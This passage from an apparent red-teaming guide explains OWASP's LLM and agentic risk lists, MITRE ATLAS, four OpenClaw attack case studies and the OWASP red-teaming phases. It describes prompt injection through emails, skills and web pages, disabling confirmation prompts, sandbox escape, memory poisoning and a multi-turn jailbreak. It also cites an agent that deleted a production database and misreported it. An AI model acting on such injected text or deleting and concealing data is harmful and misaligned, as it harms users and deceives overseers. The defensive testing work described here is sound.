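| LLM02 | Sensitive information disclosure | Sensitive information disclosure |
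| LLM03 | Supply chain | Excessive agency |
| LLM04 | Data and model poisoning | Supply chain |
| LLM05 | Improper output handling | Data and model poisoning |
| LLM06 | Excessive agency | Unbounded consumption |
| LLM07 | System prompt leakage | Misinformation |
| LLM08 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Hidden context exposure |
| LLM09 | Misinformation | Vector and embedding weaknesses |
| LLM10 | Unbounded consumption | Improper output handling |

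This can make old test records misleading. Suppose the insurer labelled its tests for unapproved payments "LLM06" in 2025, when that label meant excessive agency. If its reporting software now uses the 2026 names, those tests will appear under unbounded consumption. The report will wrongly show that the insurer has tested for runaway costs, and may show no tests for excessive agency.

The simplest precaution is to record the risk's name and full identifier, including the year, such as LLM06:2025. Contracts that require testing against the list should also specify the edition, because old versions remain in use. Ramdan found that OWASP's main web page for the list still showed the 2025 entries after the new edition came out. An explanation by the security company CrowdStrike still covers version 1.1, from October 2023.

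Testers need to update their tests as well as the labels where OWASP has widened a risk. System prompt leakage became hidden context exposure, so a tester should now try to extract tool descriptions and policies that the application has retrieved, as well as the developer's standing instructions. SC Media reports that OWASP tells developers to assume users can discover all of this. Data and model poisoning now includes tampering with fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a task.

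The 2026 edition links its ten risks to nine other frameworks and taxonomies, including MITRE ATLAS, in a single appendix that lists the version of each one used. In the 2025 edition, these links were spread across the entries. A team that reports to clients in another framework's terms can use the appendix to update its records if it knows which edition its old labels came from.

### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

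OWASP first published its list for agents in December 2025. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) explains the list's ten risks. Sotiropoulos co-leads the work on the list and sits on the project's board.

| Identifier | Risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Text in a document or email replaces the agent's task with the attacker's |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse & Exploitation | The agent does harm with a tool it has permission to use |
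| ASI03 | Identity & Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with access rights that belong to another user, agent or task |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent loads a malicious tool, prompt or other component while it runs |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code |
| ASI06 | Memory & Context Poisoning | False information in the agent's memory affects later tasks |
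| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, alters or repeats messages between agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One agent's error spreads to others |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves a harmful action because the agent's explanation looks reliable |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose and continues to act |

Some of Sotiropoulos's slides call ASI06 "Memory & Context Injection", but OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM and GenAI* uses the name in the table. Sotiropoulos says the list combines expert opinion with real incidents and followed a public consultation. Its reviewers included specialists from NIST and Microsoft's AI red team. He does not say how opinion and incidents were weighted, so the 75/25 split may not apply here.

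Several of his examples involve failures that an ordinary chatbot could not cause. A security agent might mistake harmless traffic for an attack and alert other agents, which then shut down parts of the network. For rogue agents, he cites Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it, without any attacker being involved.

His example for ASI09 is close to the insurer's situation. Someone plants a false entry in an assistant's memory. Because of that entry, the assistant tells a finance employee that a fraudulent payment meets company policy, and the employee approves it. The LLM list covers parts of this attack under poisoning and misinformation, but a tester who used only that list could easily overlook the employee's decision.

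An assessor needs both lists once the model can act. According to Invicti, OWASP intends the LLM list for a model within an application and the agentic list for a model that has tools, memory and effects on other systems. Mend.io suggests asking whether the system can use tools, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can change. If the insurer's assistant only drafted answers for employees to read, the LLM list would probably be enough. But the assistant can start payments, so the insurer should use the agentic list as well.

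The LLM list still applies to agents, which can leak another customer's file or produce output that a browser runs as code. Some risks on the agentic list may not apply, such as ASI07 if the insurer has only one agent, and the tester can record the reason instead of inventing a test.

The lists overlap considerably. If instructions in an email cause the assistant to make a payment, the finding could come under prompt injection and excessive agency on the LLM list, and under goal hijack and tool misuse on the agentic list. The tester should report it as one finding with four labels. Otherwise the client may mistake one flaw for four and think the system is worse than it is.

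### Why a ranking is not a test plan

OWASP ranks risks across many kinds of application, so a particular system may need a different order. A museum chatbot that answers questions about opening hours may have no private data and no tools. Its main risk is then misinformation, though that is only seventh on the list. For the insurer, excessive agency probably comes first because the assistant can move money.

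A low-ranked risk can still be serious. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth, the largest drop on the list. Advait Patel, a security engineer, told ReversingLabs that it fell because other risks had become more urgent, not because it had become safer. HackerDNA adds that developers already know how to fix it. If they have not fixed it in a system, an attacker may still be able to run commands on a server.

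The ranks also don't measure how much worse one risk is than the next. Organizations can disagree even about the severity of a single known flaw. Ramdan reports that Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5.

Miessler, who has led OWASP projects, argues that using data does not make OWASP's Top 10 lists scientific, because the companies that submit the data look for different flaws and report them differently. This criticism does not apply directly to the 2026 LLM list, which draws on public databases, but those databases have their own gaps, and three-quarters of the ranking still comes from a vote.

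The list also leaves out much of what a tester needs to start work, including how many attempts to make, what counts as success for a particular system and when to stop. Testers can take test cases from OWASP's AI Testing Guide and attack methods from MITRE ATLAS. A supplier that claims to have tested for all ten risks may have tried only one prompt for each. The claim also does not prove that the supplier has met its legal duties, because neither list is a compliance framework, as CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* points out.

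HackerDNA recommends ordering tests by how much damage the model could do and leaving simple chat jailbreaks until last. To find the most dangerous systems quickly, the 2026 edition uses what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": an agent can read private data, reads content from strangers, and can send information out. The insurer's assistant meets all three conditions if it reads claim files and customers' emails and can reply to them. A tester would start by trying to get data from a claim file into a reply, which covers at least three entries on the LLM list. Removing any one of the three abilities closes that route, whatever wording an attacker uses.

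## MITRE ATLAS: a catalogue of attacker behaviour, applied to OpenClaw

Testers can learn from OWASP's ranked lists which failures to look for, but they still have to work out how an attacker would cause them. MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a free public catalogue that helps with this by breaking attacks on AI systems into steps. MITRE (2023) bases the entries on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups, and names internal red teaming among the intended uses.

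ATLAS follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for ordinary networks. MITRE made the first version with Microsoft and others in 2020 and relaunched it as ATLAS in 2021. At the launch, 14 of its 16 tactics came from ATT&CK (MITRE, 2021), so security staff who use ATT&CK can read ATLAS with little extra training.

### How the catalogue works

A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a way of reaching it. Some techniques have sub-techniques, which are more specific versions. A mitigation is a defence against one or more techniques. A case study lists the techniques used in a single attack, in the order the attacker used them. Every entry has a fixed identifier, such as AML.T0051, so two companies can be sure they are referring to the same thing.

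The website shows the tactics as columns, with the techniques underneath. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, from a company that trains security analysts, explains all 16 tactics:

| Tactic | The attacker's goal |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Find out about the target and its AI systems |
| Resource Development | Obtain the data, tools and infrastructure for the attack |
| Initial Access | Get a first foothold |
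| AI Model Access | Reach the model, for example through a chat window or by obtaining its files |
| Execution | Run malicious code, including through the AI system |
| Persistence | Keep the foothold |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain wider permissions |
| Defense Evasion | Avoid detection and get past safeguards |
| Credential Access | Steal account names, passwords and keys |
| Discovery | Learn how the AI system is set up |
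| Collection | Gather data worth taking |
| AI Attack Staging | Prepare an attack on the model itself |
| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised systems |
| Exfiltration | Take data or the model out |
| Lateral Movement | Move from one system to another |
| Impact | Manipulate, damage or misuse the AI system |

ATLAS has two tactics that ATT&CK lacks, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. A 2020 case from Microsoft's red team shows why MITRE added them. The testers attacked an internal model that approved or refused requests for cloud computing resources. They sent it enough queries to build a working copy, found inputs that the copy handled wrongly, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. Sending the queries required model access, and building the copy staged the attack. The testers never touched the system's code, so a catalogue of network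 intrusions would have covered little of what they did.

### One entry from tactic to mitigation

ATLAS lists prompt injection as AML.T0051. According to MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection*, its effects can persist throughout a session, and it can give an attacker a first foothold. But PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS data, lists the technique under Execution, so a tester who looked only under Initial Access could miss it.

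The technique has three sub-techniques: *Direct*, *Indirect* and *Triggered*. MITRE's *Indirect* covers multimedia as well as text. MITRE added *Triggered* in September 2025 for instructions that take effect when a user does something or an event occurs in the system.

PromptRiskDB links the technique to a mitigation called AI Telemetry Logging (AML.M0024), which applies during deployment and maintenance. Suppose a customer's email contains hidden instructions and the insurer's assistant starts a payment after reading it. Good logs let an investigator find the email and see which tool the assistant called, but they don't stop the payment. A tester therefore cannot treat a listed mitigation as proof that the technique will fail. The entry gives the tester a class of attack and a defence to examine, but the tester still has to write the test.

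### What the maturity label measures

Since September 2025, MITRE has labelled each technique by the strength of the evidence that attackers can use it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

- Feasible means that the technique has worked in research or an academic setting.
- Demonstrated means that it has worked in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized means that an attacker has used it in a real incident.

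Users can filter the matrix by these labels, so a team with a week to test a chatbot can start with techniques that attackers have already used. One case study submitted to ATLAS describes a real attack on a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority. MITRE put the losses at more than $77 million.

The maturity label records the best evidence for a technique, not how often attackers use it or how much damage they do. A technique that one criminal used once has the same label as one that criminals use every day. A technique labelled "feasible" may still work well, because a new attack may begin in a research paper and spread quickly. A tester should therefore use maturity to decide what to try first, but not convert it into a probability.

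### Versions and the growth in agent techniques

The counts change often, so any figure needs a date. MITRE (2026) lists 16 tactics and 101 techniques in its data file for release 2026.05, dated 27 May 2026. CyberDefenders counts 57 case studies in that release and about 170 techniques including sub-techniques, so about 69 of those are sub-techniques.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
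|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | About 69 | 57 |

Secondary sources often give different totals because they count different things or use old releases. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, lists 35 mitigations and 170 techniques, evidently including sub-techniques. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 techniques for November 2025, which is between MITRE's figures for September and May. A client who sees "101 techniques" in one supplier's report and "170" in another's may be looking at counts of the same release.

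ATLAS is still much smaller than ATT&CK. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) counts 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks alone in the October 2026 version of ATT&CK. ATLAS is smaller partly because it omits most ordinary intrusion methods, which ATT&CK covers. An assessor who tests the insurer's assistant together with the servers behind it therefore needs both frameworks.

Most of the additions that matter for LLM testers concern agents. The September 2025 release added techniques for poisoning an agent's memory or conversation, changing its configuration, finding out which tools it has, taking credentials from its settings or document store, and sending data out through its tools. MITRE developed these with Zenity, which sells security for AI agents and had already compiled an open list of attacks on them.

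Zenity also contributed to the first update of 2026. One of the new techniques, AI Agent Clickbait, covers web pages designed to make a browsing agent click, copy or download something. Others cover harvesting credentials through an agent's tools, planting false data where an agent will find it, and using an agent's tools to destroy data. The update also included a case study of SesameOp, a backdoor whose operators sent commands through OpenAI's Assistants service. The traffic could pass for normal use of an AI product. The attackers used the AI service to communicate and did not target it, so a company could face this technique even if it had never built an AI application.

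Zenity has a commercial interest in the agent risks it helps to catalogue, which is a reason to check the evidence behind an entry. The maturity label and the case studies make that easier. The commercial interest doesn't make the techniques wrong, and Zenity's researchers probably see attacks that others don't.

Much of the recent work came from Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense began with the ATLAS team in 2024. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) described the project's purpose as quickly sharing information about incidents and new weaknesses. The centre's *2025 Impact Report* calls Secure AI its largest project so far, with 17 members, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Siemens.

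Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit this phase of Secure AI with helping to develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. MITRE also moved to monthly releases and created a rapid response report for major events. Frequent updates keep the catalogue closer to current products, but a test plan can be out of date within weeks. A team that tests once a year should compare its old plan with the current release before testing.

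### The OpenClaw investigation

MITRE's first rapid response report covered OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that carries out tasks on its user's computer. According to *OpenClaw Threat Intelligence Report* (Beardslee, 2026), the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger launched it in November 2025. It became popular in late January 2026 under the names Clawdbot and Moltbot, and by early February more than 145,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred it. The assistant could run any command on the computer, stored its credentials in plain text, remembered earlier sessions and accepted unvetted add-ons called skills.

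MITRE (2026) examined four incidents that took place between 25 January and 3 February and published its report on 9 February.

In the first, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the public internet. The researcher could read the credentials for connected applications in the agent's configuration file. The researcher also used the exposed chat, which was working as its developer intended, to make the agent use its skills and to gain full control of its container, the isolated environment in which it ran.

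In the second, researchers hid a malicious prompt in a skill and shared it on ClawdHub, a public registry of OpenClaw add-ons. When a user's agent ran the skill, the prompt could make the agent run any code the researchers chose. The researchers exploited flaws in the registry, and the skill reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. MITRE's summary does not make clear whether 4,000 people downloaded the skill or the researchers inflated the counter, but in either case a high download count was poor evidence that a skill was safe.

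The third began with a single click on a malicious link. The linked page made the victim's browser send a request to OpenClaw on the same computer, a method called cross-site request forgery. The attacker could then turn off confirmation requests in the agent's settings, leave the isolated environment and run commands on the computer itself. The attack took milliseconds. The flaw's public identifier is CVE-2026-25253.

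The fourth came from the AI security company HiddenLayer. Its researchers hid instructions on a web page, disguised as the special markers OpenClaw used to control its model. An agent that read the page called a powerful tool without asking for permission, and the resulting script added lasting instructions to the agent's future system prompts. The researchers could then send the agent new commands from a remote server.

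MITRE published a case study for each incident and a table of the techniques involved. Matching its summaries to the names in the catalogue gives roughly the following sequences:

| Case study | Main ATLAS techniques, in order |
|---|---|
| AML.CS0048, exposed control pages | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration; LLM Prompt Injection: Direct; AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| AML.CS0049, poisoned skill | AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software; LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect; AI Agent Tool Invocation |
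| AML.CS0050, one-click attack | User Execution: Malicious Link; Modify AI Agent Configuration; Escape to Host |
| AML.CS0051, remote control | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect; AI Agent Tool Invocation; AI Agent Context Poisoning |

Researchers produced all four OpenClaw cases. CyberDefenders describes ATLAS case studies as real attacks on real systems, which a reader could take to mean crimes with victims. The OpenClaw cases show that the attacks were possible, but not how many users suffered one.

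NCC Group's *Securing Agentic AI* reports that the security company's investigators found openly malicious skills that gave remote attackers access to the OpenClaw server's command line. This separate evidence supports MITRE's decision to label software supply chain compromise "realized". Exfiltration through an agent's tools has the same label in the table, but most of the other techniques, including prompt injection, are labelled "demonstrated". PromptRiskDB's copy of the main catalogue, however, lists prompt injection as "realized". MITRE may have rated some techniques only for their use against OpenClaw, but its report does not explain the difference.

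MITRE also says it discovered seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw. The table does not mark these seven, and it includes several techniques already in the September 2025 release, such as Modify AI Agent Configuration. According to the report, attackers or researchers had used all of the techniques elsewhere. The number is therefore better evidence of how quickly MITRE was adding techniques than of how unusual OpenClaw was.

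### Where the attacks met

MITRE drew the four attacks as one graph to find the steps they had in common. Sundar's announcement of the report, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (2026), calls these steps "chokepoint techniques". They were direct and indirect prompt injection, the use of the agent's tools, and changes to the agent's configuration.

A chokepoint is useful to a defender because one control there can interrupt several attacks, but a common step is only a chokepoint if the attacker has no way around it. Judging by MITRE's summaries, prompts played a part in three of the incidents, whereas the one-click attack relied on a flaw in how OpenClaw accepted requests from a browser. A perfect defence against prompt injection would not have stopped that attack. The flaw was a conventional software flaw in an AI product, like the outdated video component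 that Microsoft's red team exploited.

Four incidents involving one product are also a small sample. Researchers were looking for flaws in OpenClaw because it had just become popular, and they published the most striking ones. The pattern is good enough to guide a first test of a similar agent, but not to predict what attackers will do most often.

MITRE recommends guardrails for prompt injection, along with restrictions on which tools an agent can use after it has read untrusted data. The restrictions, which apply David C's advice about reducing privileges, are probably more dependable than the guardrails.

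OpenClaw's memory stored text from web pages, the user's commands and the output of skills in the same way, with no record of how far to trust each one and no expiry date. An instruction from a malicious page could therefore carry as much weight a week later as a request from the user. MITRE recommends hardening the memory and separating the agent's components. For example, the part that reads web pages could pass a summary to the part that acts, but be unable to write to the acting part's memory or use its tools.

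MITRE also recommends narrower permissions for tools and human approval for sensitive actions. OpenClaw required no approval to delete files, use credentials or send data out. Requiring approval would help, but Microsoft's testers regularly got past it in other agents, so narrower permissions should come first.

MITRE's advice is weakest on the agent's configuration. It lists changes to the configuration as one of the recurring steps, but gives the mitigation as "Still Under Investigation". It gives the same entry for malicious links and for escape from the isolated environment, so MITRE's report contained no recommended defence against any of the three main steps in the one-click attack. Operators could still install a corrected version, keep control pages off the public internet, and store safety settings where neither the agent nor a web page could change them.

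Skills are hard to scan for malicious content. OpenClaw added automatic scanning by VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. NCC Group found that the scans, which use language models, could not properly tell detailed instructions in a legitimate skill from prompt injection, and produced many false alarms. Because a skill consists largely of instructions to a model, the scanner has the same difficulty as the agent in telling legitimate text from hostile text.

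### Planning a red team exercise

A red team can choose scenarios from ATLAS by starting with the access an attacker would have. CyberDefenders suggests going through the matrix one tactic at a time. Attackers can try to copy or deceive a model that has a public interface, poison a model that learns from users' data, or use prompt injection to trigger real actions through a model that has tools. The insurer rents its model and does not retrain it, so its testers can leave out most techniques for poisoning training data and record why.

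The testers can then join the remaining techniques into a realistic sequence. One for the insurer might have three steps:

1. The testers put harmless instructions in an email from an imaginary customer (LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect).
2. They check whether the assistant retrieves a second imaginary customer's claim file (Data from AI Services: RAG Databases).
3. They check whether it includes details from that file in its reply (Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation).

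If the document search enforces access rights, the attack stops at the second step. The testers should still test the third step separately by giving the assistant the file themselves. Otherwise, they won't learn whether the third step has a working control of its own, and if it doesn't, a later fault in the search could let the attack continue.

If the testers label each step in the sequence with its technique, the insurer's staff can see where they could have detected or stopped the attack and look up the mitigations. Each label should include the ATLAS release, as in "AML.T0051.001, ATLAS 2026.05". The same finding can also carry OWASP's labels, which describe the kind of risk.

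Testers can use MITRE's case studies as scenarios if they change the details. The insurer's assistant may have no skills and no access to a command line, so a direct copy of the OpenClaw attack would not show whether it is vulnerable. A team could instead keep the HiddenLayer case's route from untrusted text to lasting instructions, and check whether text on a web page can alter the assistant's instructions in later sessions.

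### Caldera and what is available now

Emulation means imitating the known behaviour of a particular kind of attacker, usually so that defenders can check whether they would notice it. MITRE's emulation platform, Caldera, lets teams build profiles of attackers and run their steps automatically. Testers who want to use Caldera to run attacks from the ATLAS matrix against a chatbot need to know which parts of that tooling exist.

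| Tool | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Arsenal and Almanac | Add ATLAS techniques and attacker profiles to Caldera | Released in early 2023 |
| ATLAS Navigator | Browse and annotate the matrix | Released |
| ATLAS Agent | Answer questions about the catalogue | Planned in May 2026 and since released |
| Chatbot emulation code | Run prompt injection scenarios against an organisation's chatbot | Public release planned as of May 2026 |
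| New Caldera plugins | Run the newer scenarios through Caldera | Planned as of May 2026 |

The released Caldera plugin, Arsenal, suits an older kind of target, a company that hosts its own models. According to MITRE, its abilities in June 2023 included finding machine-learning services on a network, collecting files from the TensorFlow software library, looking for graphics processors and gaining access to models that run on the server program TorchServe. They imitate an intruder in such a company's network. The insurer uses a rented model, so its testers would learn little about the chat assistant from these abilities.

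Arsenal also seems to have received little maintenance since its release. As of November 2024, the Ecosyste.ms record of its code, *mitre-atlas/arsenal*, showed no changes after August 2023. The tool may still work, but it predates nearly all of the agent techniques.

Cunningham and Dotter report that the Secure AI project has written the first of its newer scenarios, which include prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. The scenario code uses Ansible, a common tool for automating computer administration, and lets the user choose which model to test. They plan to continue work on releasing the code publicly and integrating it with Caldera in the next phase. MITRE has since published the ATLAS Agent on GitHub, but that tool helps people search the catalogue and does not carry out attacks.

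Until the new code is available, a team can take techniques from ATLAS and run the prompts with another tool, such as Microsoft's PyRIT, but the team will have to add the ATLAS labels itself. Caldera is still useful for the ordinary network steps before and after the attack on the model.

### Automated tests of a mitigation

Testers can also start with a mitigation from the catalogue and measure whether it works. Wilson (2025) did this for generative AI guidelines, which are instructions that a developer gives a model to steer its behaviour. The paper, *Automating Generative AI Guidelines*, was published by the cybersecurity training organisation SANS. Wilson concludes that automated tests during the build stage can measure how well these guidelines work against prompt injection. Developers call this "shift-left" testing because it moves the test to the left on a development timeline.

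Early testing is useful because a developer can change an instruction in minutes, whereas a problem found after release may already have affected customers. It also addresses one objection to red teaming, that it tends to come too late to influence the design. Developers can rerun automated tests whenever the system prompt or model changes.

Wilson's conclusion is about measuring guidelines. A team could run excellent tests and still find that its guidelines work badly. The tests are most useful for comparing two versions of a guideline or noticing that a change has weakened the system.

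A team running such tests has to allow for chance. Suppose it runs 100 independent injection attempts against each new build and 10 succeed. The standard error of the success rate is the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 / 100, or 3 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 16%. If the next build scores 13%, the developers have little reason to think it is worse. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many attempts. If a system's true rate is 10%, a rule that blocks every build scoring above 10% would block it nearly half the time, even if nothing had changed.

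Another weakness of fixed tests is that developers who see the same attacks every day may adjust the guideline until it stops those attacks and little else. A red team can counter this by keeping some attacks out of the automatic set and adding new ones after each exercise.

### Does ATLAS cover attacks between agents?

One criticism of ATLAS is that it leaves out attacks in which one agent deceives or compromises another. The criticism is fair when ATLAS is compared with OWASP's list for agents, which has separate entries for insecure communication between agents and for failures that spread from agent to agent.

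The current matrix addresses part of the criticism. *MITRE ATLAS*, an online guide to the catalogue, lists Command and Control as AML.TA0014 and Lateral Movement as AML.TA0015. The matrix had 15 tactics in September 2025 and has 16 now. Lateral Movement has the highest number, so it is probably the one MITRE added. If so, a critic who used the September release would have found no column for an attacker who moves from one system to the next.

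Testers can also use general techniques to describe many attacks between agents. If a compromised research agent sends hidden instructions to the insurer's payment agent, the message is an indirect prompt injection. If the payment agent stores the instructions, that is context poisoning, and if it then starts a payment, that is tool invocation.

This description, though, treats the research agent as just another source of text, when the payment agent may trust its messages more than an email from a stranger. The flaw could be that the payment agent never checks who sent a message, or that it accepts a false claim to have a manager's permission. The criticism is too strong if it means that ATLAS cannot represent such attacks at all. But none of the agent techniques that MITRE added in September 2025 deals specifically with forged messages between agents, and neither do the five that Zenity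 describes from the first update of 2026.

For a system with several agents, a tester can use OWASP's entry on communication between agents to define the test and ATLAS to describe the steps. MITRE updates the catalogue monthly, so it is worth searching the latest release for a closer match before writing the report.

### Why coverage is not security

Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, recommends that teams assess ATLAS for threat modelling. It has found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. ATLAS's matrix of 101 techniques can also become a checkbox exercise. Security companies often colour in the techniques their products address and present the share as coverage, and Zenity suggests measuring an organisation's maturity partly by the percentage of relevant techniques it monitors.

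Gray Swan's *MITRE ATLAS Coverage Map* (2026) shows how much such figures depend on what a company counts. Gray Swan, which sells AI red teaming and protection, claims direct coverage of 13 of 14 tactics (93%) and 83% of what it calls key techniques. MITRE itself listed 15 tactics at the time. On the same map, Gray Swan covers only 6 of 14 techniques that ATLAS added for agents in autumn 2025 (43%). This lowest figure is the most relevant to the insurer, whose agent can start payments, though a customer with a simple chatbot might reasonably look at the higher ones.

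Gray Swan deserves some credit for publishing the lower figure. Tactic coverage is an especially generous measure, because a tactic can contain many techniques and a company may need to address only one of them to count the tactic as covered.

Testing every technique would still leave gaps, because each technique has many variations. Indirect prompt injection, for example, can arrive in an email, a scanned document or the description of a tool. A team that tests one email can mark the technique as covered without having tested the other two. Coverage also doesn't measure how strong a defence is, and a guardrail that stops most attempts may still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

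MITRE's own researchers have found the same problem with ATT&CK, which companies have used in this way for much longer. *Windows Security Case Study Part 2*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, examined Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China. It found that high coverage of techniques could hide imprecise or easily evaded detection rules, as well as gaps in coverage of the different ways to carry out each technique. The Center now has a separate project, Summiting the Pyramid, to help defenders measure the depth and quality of their detection. The case study concerns Windows computers, but its reasoning applies at least as strongly to prompts, since an attacker can reword a sentence more easily than rewrite a program.

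ATLAS also covers only what attackers do. If a chatbot invents a refund policy for an honest customer, or a coding agent deletes a database by mistake, no attacker is involved, and the matrix may not contain a matching technique. Testers need other sources for these failures.

A more informative coverage map would show, for each relevant technique, which variations the team tried, how many attempts it made, how many succeeded, and which version of the system it tested. It should also label blank cells to separate techniques that don't apply from those the team had no time to test. A client could then tell a single failed email attack from 200 varied attempts, which are very different evidence even though both would turn the same cell green.

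## The OWASP Red Teaming Guide and Manual: running an engagement from scope to retest

Testers can use OWASP's lists and MITRE ATLAS to decide what to look for, but they still need a procedure for the engagement, from agreeing what they may attack to checking that a fix works. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (January 2025) describes what to examine, and its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual* (October 2026) sets out the work in order.

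An invented online shop can illustrate both. Its support assistant reads customers' emails, retrieves the relevant policy documents, writes replies and can issue refunds, but an employee must approve any refund over $100. The shop accepts returns for 30 days. The assistant also keeps notes on each case, which it reads when the customer writes again. The shop rents the model from another company.

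### The four layers of the 2025 Guide

The Guide divides a system into four layers and has a checklist for each.

| Layer | What testers examine | A question about the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Weaknesses in the model itself, such as bias and toxic output | Does it answer the same complaint differently if the customer's name changes? |
| Implementation | The prompts, guardrails and filters around the model | Does the email filter also check attachments? |
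| System | The whole application, including its storage and its connections to other services | Does the refund service check the order itself? |
| Runtime | How users or outside agents might manipulate the system while it runs | Can a customer wear down a refusal over several emails? |

OWASP advises beginners to start with the applications that matter most to the business or handle sensitive data. The team should include AI engineers and security specialists, and if possible someone from ethics or compliance. According to a summary by the newsletter Resilient Cyber, OWASP also wants testers to consider both the attacker and the person a failure would affect. At the shop, that person could be an honest customer whose valid refund the assistant refuses.

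The Guide suggests that applications for internal use may be less risky than those open to the public, which is often true but depends on whose text the application reads. Even if only the shop's employees could use the assistant, it would still read emails from strangers, and any of those emails could contain hidden instructions.

The Guide is a primer, so a team could read all of it and still not know how to begin an engagement. OWASP planned to follow it with papers on practical procedures and detailed scenarios, and the Manual provides most of that material.

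### The Manual's eight phases

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) came out on 20 October 2026. It covers models, applications, agents, and systems that handle images or sound. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the Manual, described its eight phases in July, when the draft was open for public comment. OWASP's release page lists the same phases in the same order, so the structure evidently stayed the same, but details may have changed.

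NeuralTrust explains the purpose of each phase without formally listing what goes in and what comes out. For the most part, these follow from its descriptions:

| Phase | What the testers start with | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning and scoping | The client's concerns and a list of its AI systems | A written scope, rules of engagement and a definition of success |
| 2. Reconnaissance | The scope and access to the system | A profile of the system's behaviour and defences |
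| 3. Surface mapping | The profile and any design documents | A map of the ways in, and a test plan |
| 4. Exploitation | The test plan | A record of every attempt, including failures |
| 5. Persistence and escalation | The attacks that worked | Evidence of whether they last or reach further |
| 6. Post-exploitation and impact | The confirmed attacks | A severity rating with reasons |
| 7. Evaluation and reporting | The records and ratings | Success rates and a report for each audience |
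| 8. Remediation | The report | Repairs, detection rules, regression tests and a retest |

A regression test is one that developers rerun after every change to make sure an old fault hasn't returned.

NeuralTrust has a commercial interest in the Manual because it sells protection for AI systems. The draft's appendix included the company's own jailbreak, Echo Chamber, which gets a model to refer back to its earlier answers over several messages until its safeguards weaken. The method can still be a good example, but its inclusion isn't evidence that it is the most important jailbreak to try.

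### Planning, reconnaissance and mapping

In the planning phase, the client and the testers agree on the test's goals and what the testers may do. OWASP advises organisations to identify all their AI systems first and rate each by its autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and the damage it could do. The shop's assistant would rank above a tool that drafts product descriptions because the assistant can pay out money.

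The shop worries that a customer who has missed the return deadline could send an email that leads the assistant to issue a refund anyway. Before they start, the testers decide that an attempt succeeds if the refund service accepts the payment, whatever the assistant writes in its reply. If the assistant promises a refund but doesn't issue one, they will report that separately.

The rules of engagement allow the testers to use only invented customers and a copy of the system connected to a dummy payment provider. If a message reaches a real customer, they must stop and phone a named employee. The copy's only internet connection is to the rented model. This restriction is needed because tests in 2026 reached outside companies, and a written limit alone can't stop an agent. The shop also checks that its contract with the model's provider permits this kind of testing.

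A common planning mistake is to define the scope as "the chatbot". The testers may then lack permission to attack the refund service, where the shop could make the most dependable repair.

During reconnaissance, testers find out how the system behaves and what defenses it has. For example, NeuralTrust describes inferring a model's family from how it refuses unsafe requests. The shop's testers start by messaging the assistant as ordinary customers. When they ask how long a refund takes, the assistant mentions that refunds up to $100 are automatic. A model can invent details about its own tools, so they check this claim against the refund logs.

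Testers can easily waste days at this stage working out what the client could explain in five minutes. Withholding the information makes sense if the shop wants to know how much an outsider could discover. If it mainly wants to find faults, the testers could spend one day as outsiders and then ask for the design documents.

Surface mapping means finding every point where someone can reach or influence the system. Testers mark the trust boundaries, where information passes from a less trusted source to a more trusted part of the system, and the guardrails that protect those boundaries. They then add known threats from OWASP's lists and ATLAS to turn the map into a test plan.

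The shop's assistant reads emails, attachments, policy documents and its own case notes. Anyone can send it an email or an attachment. Only employees can edit the policy documents, so an attacker would first need an employee's account. The assistant writes the case notes by summarising emails from strangers, so the notes can also contain an attacker's text. The testers therefore put the emails and attachments first and the case notes next.

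Testers who copy the map from the design documents can miss a route the designers didn't intend. For example, the documents may show the assistant reading only the newest message in an email, when the software also passes on the older messages quoted below it.

### Attacking the assistant

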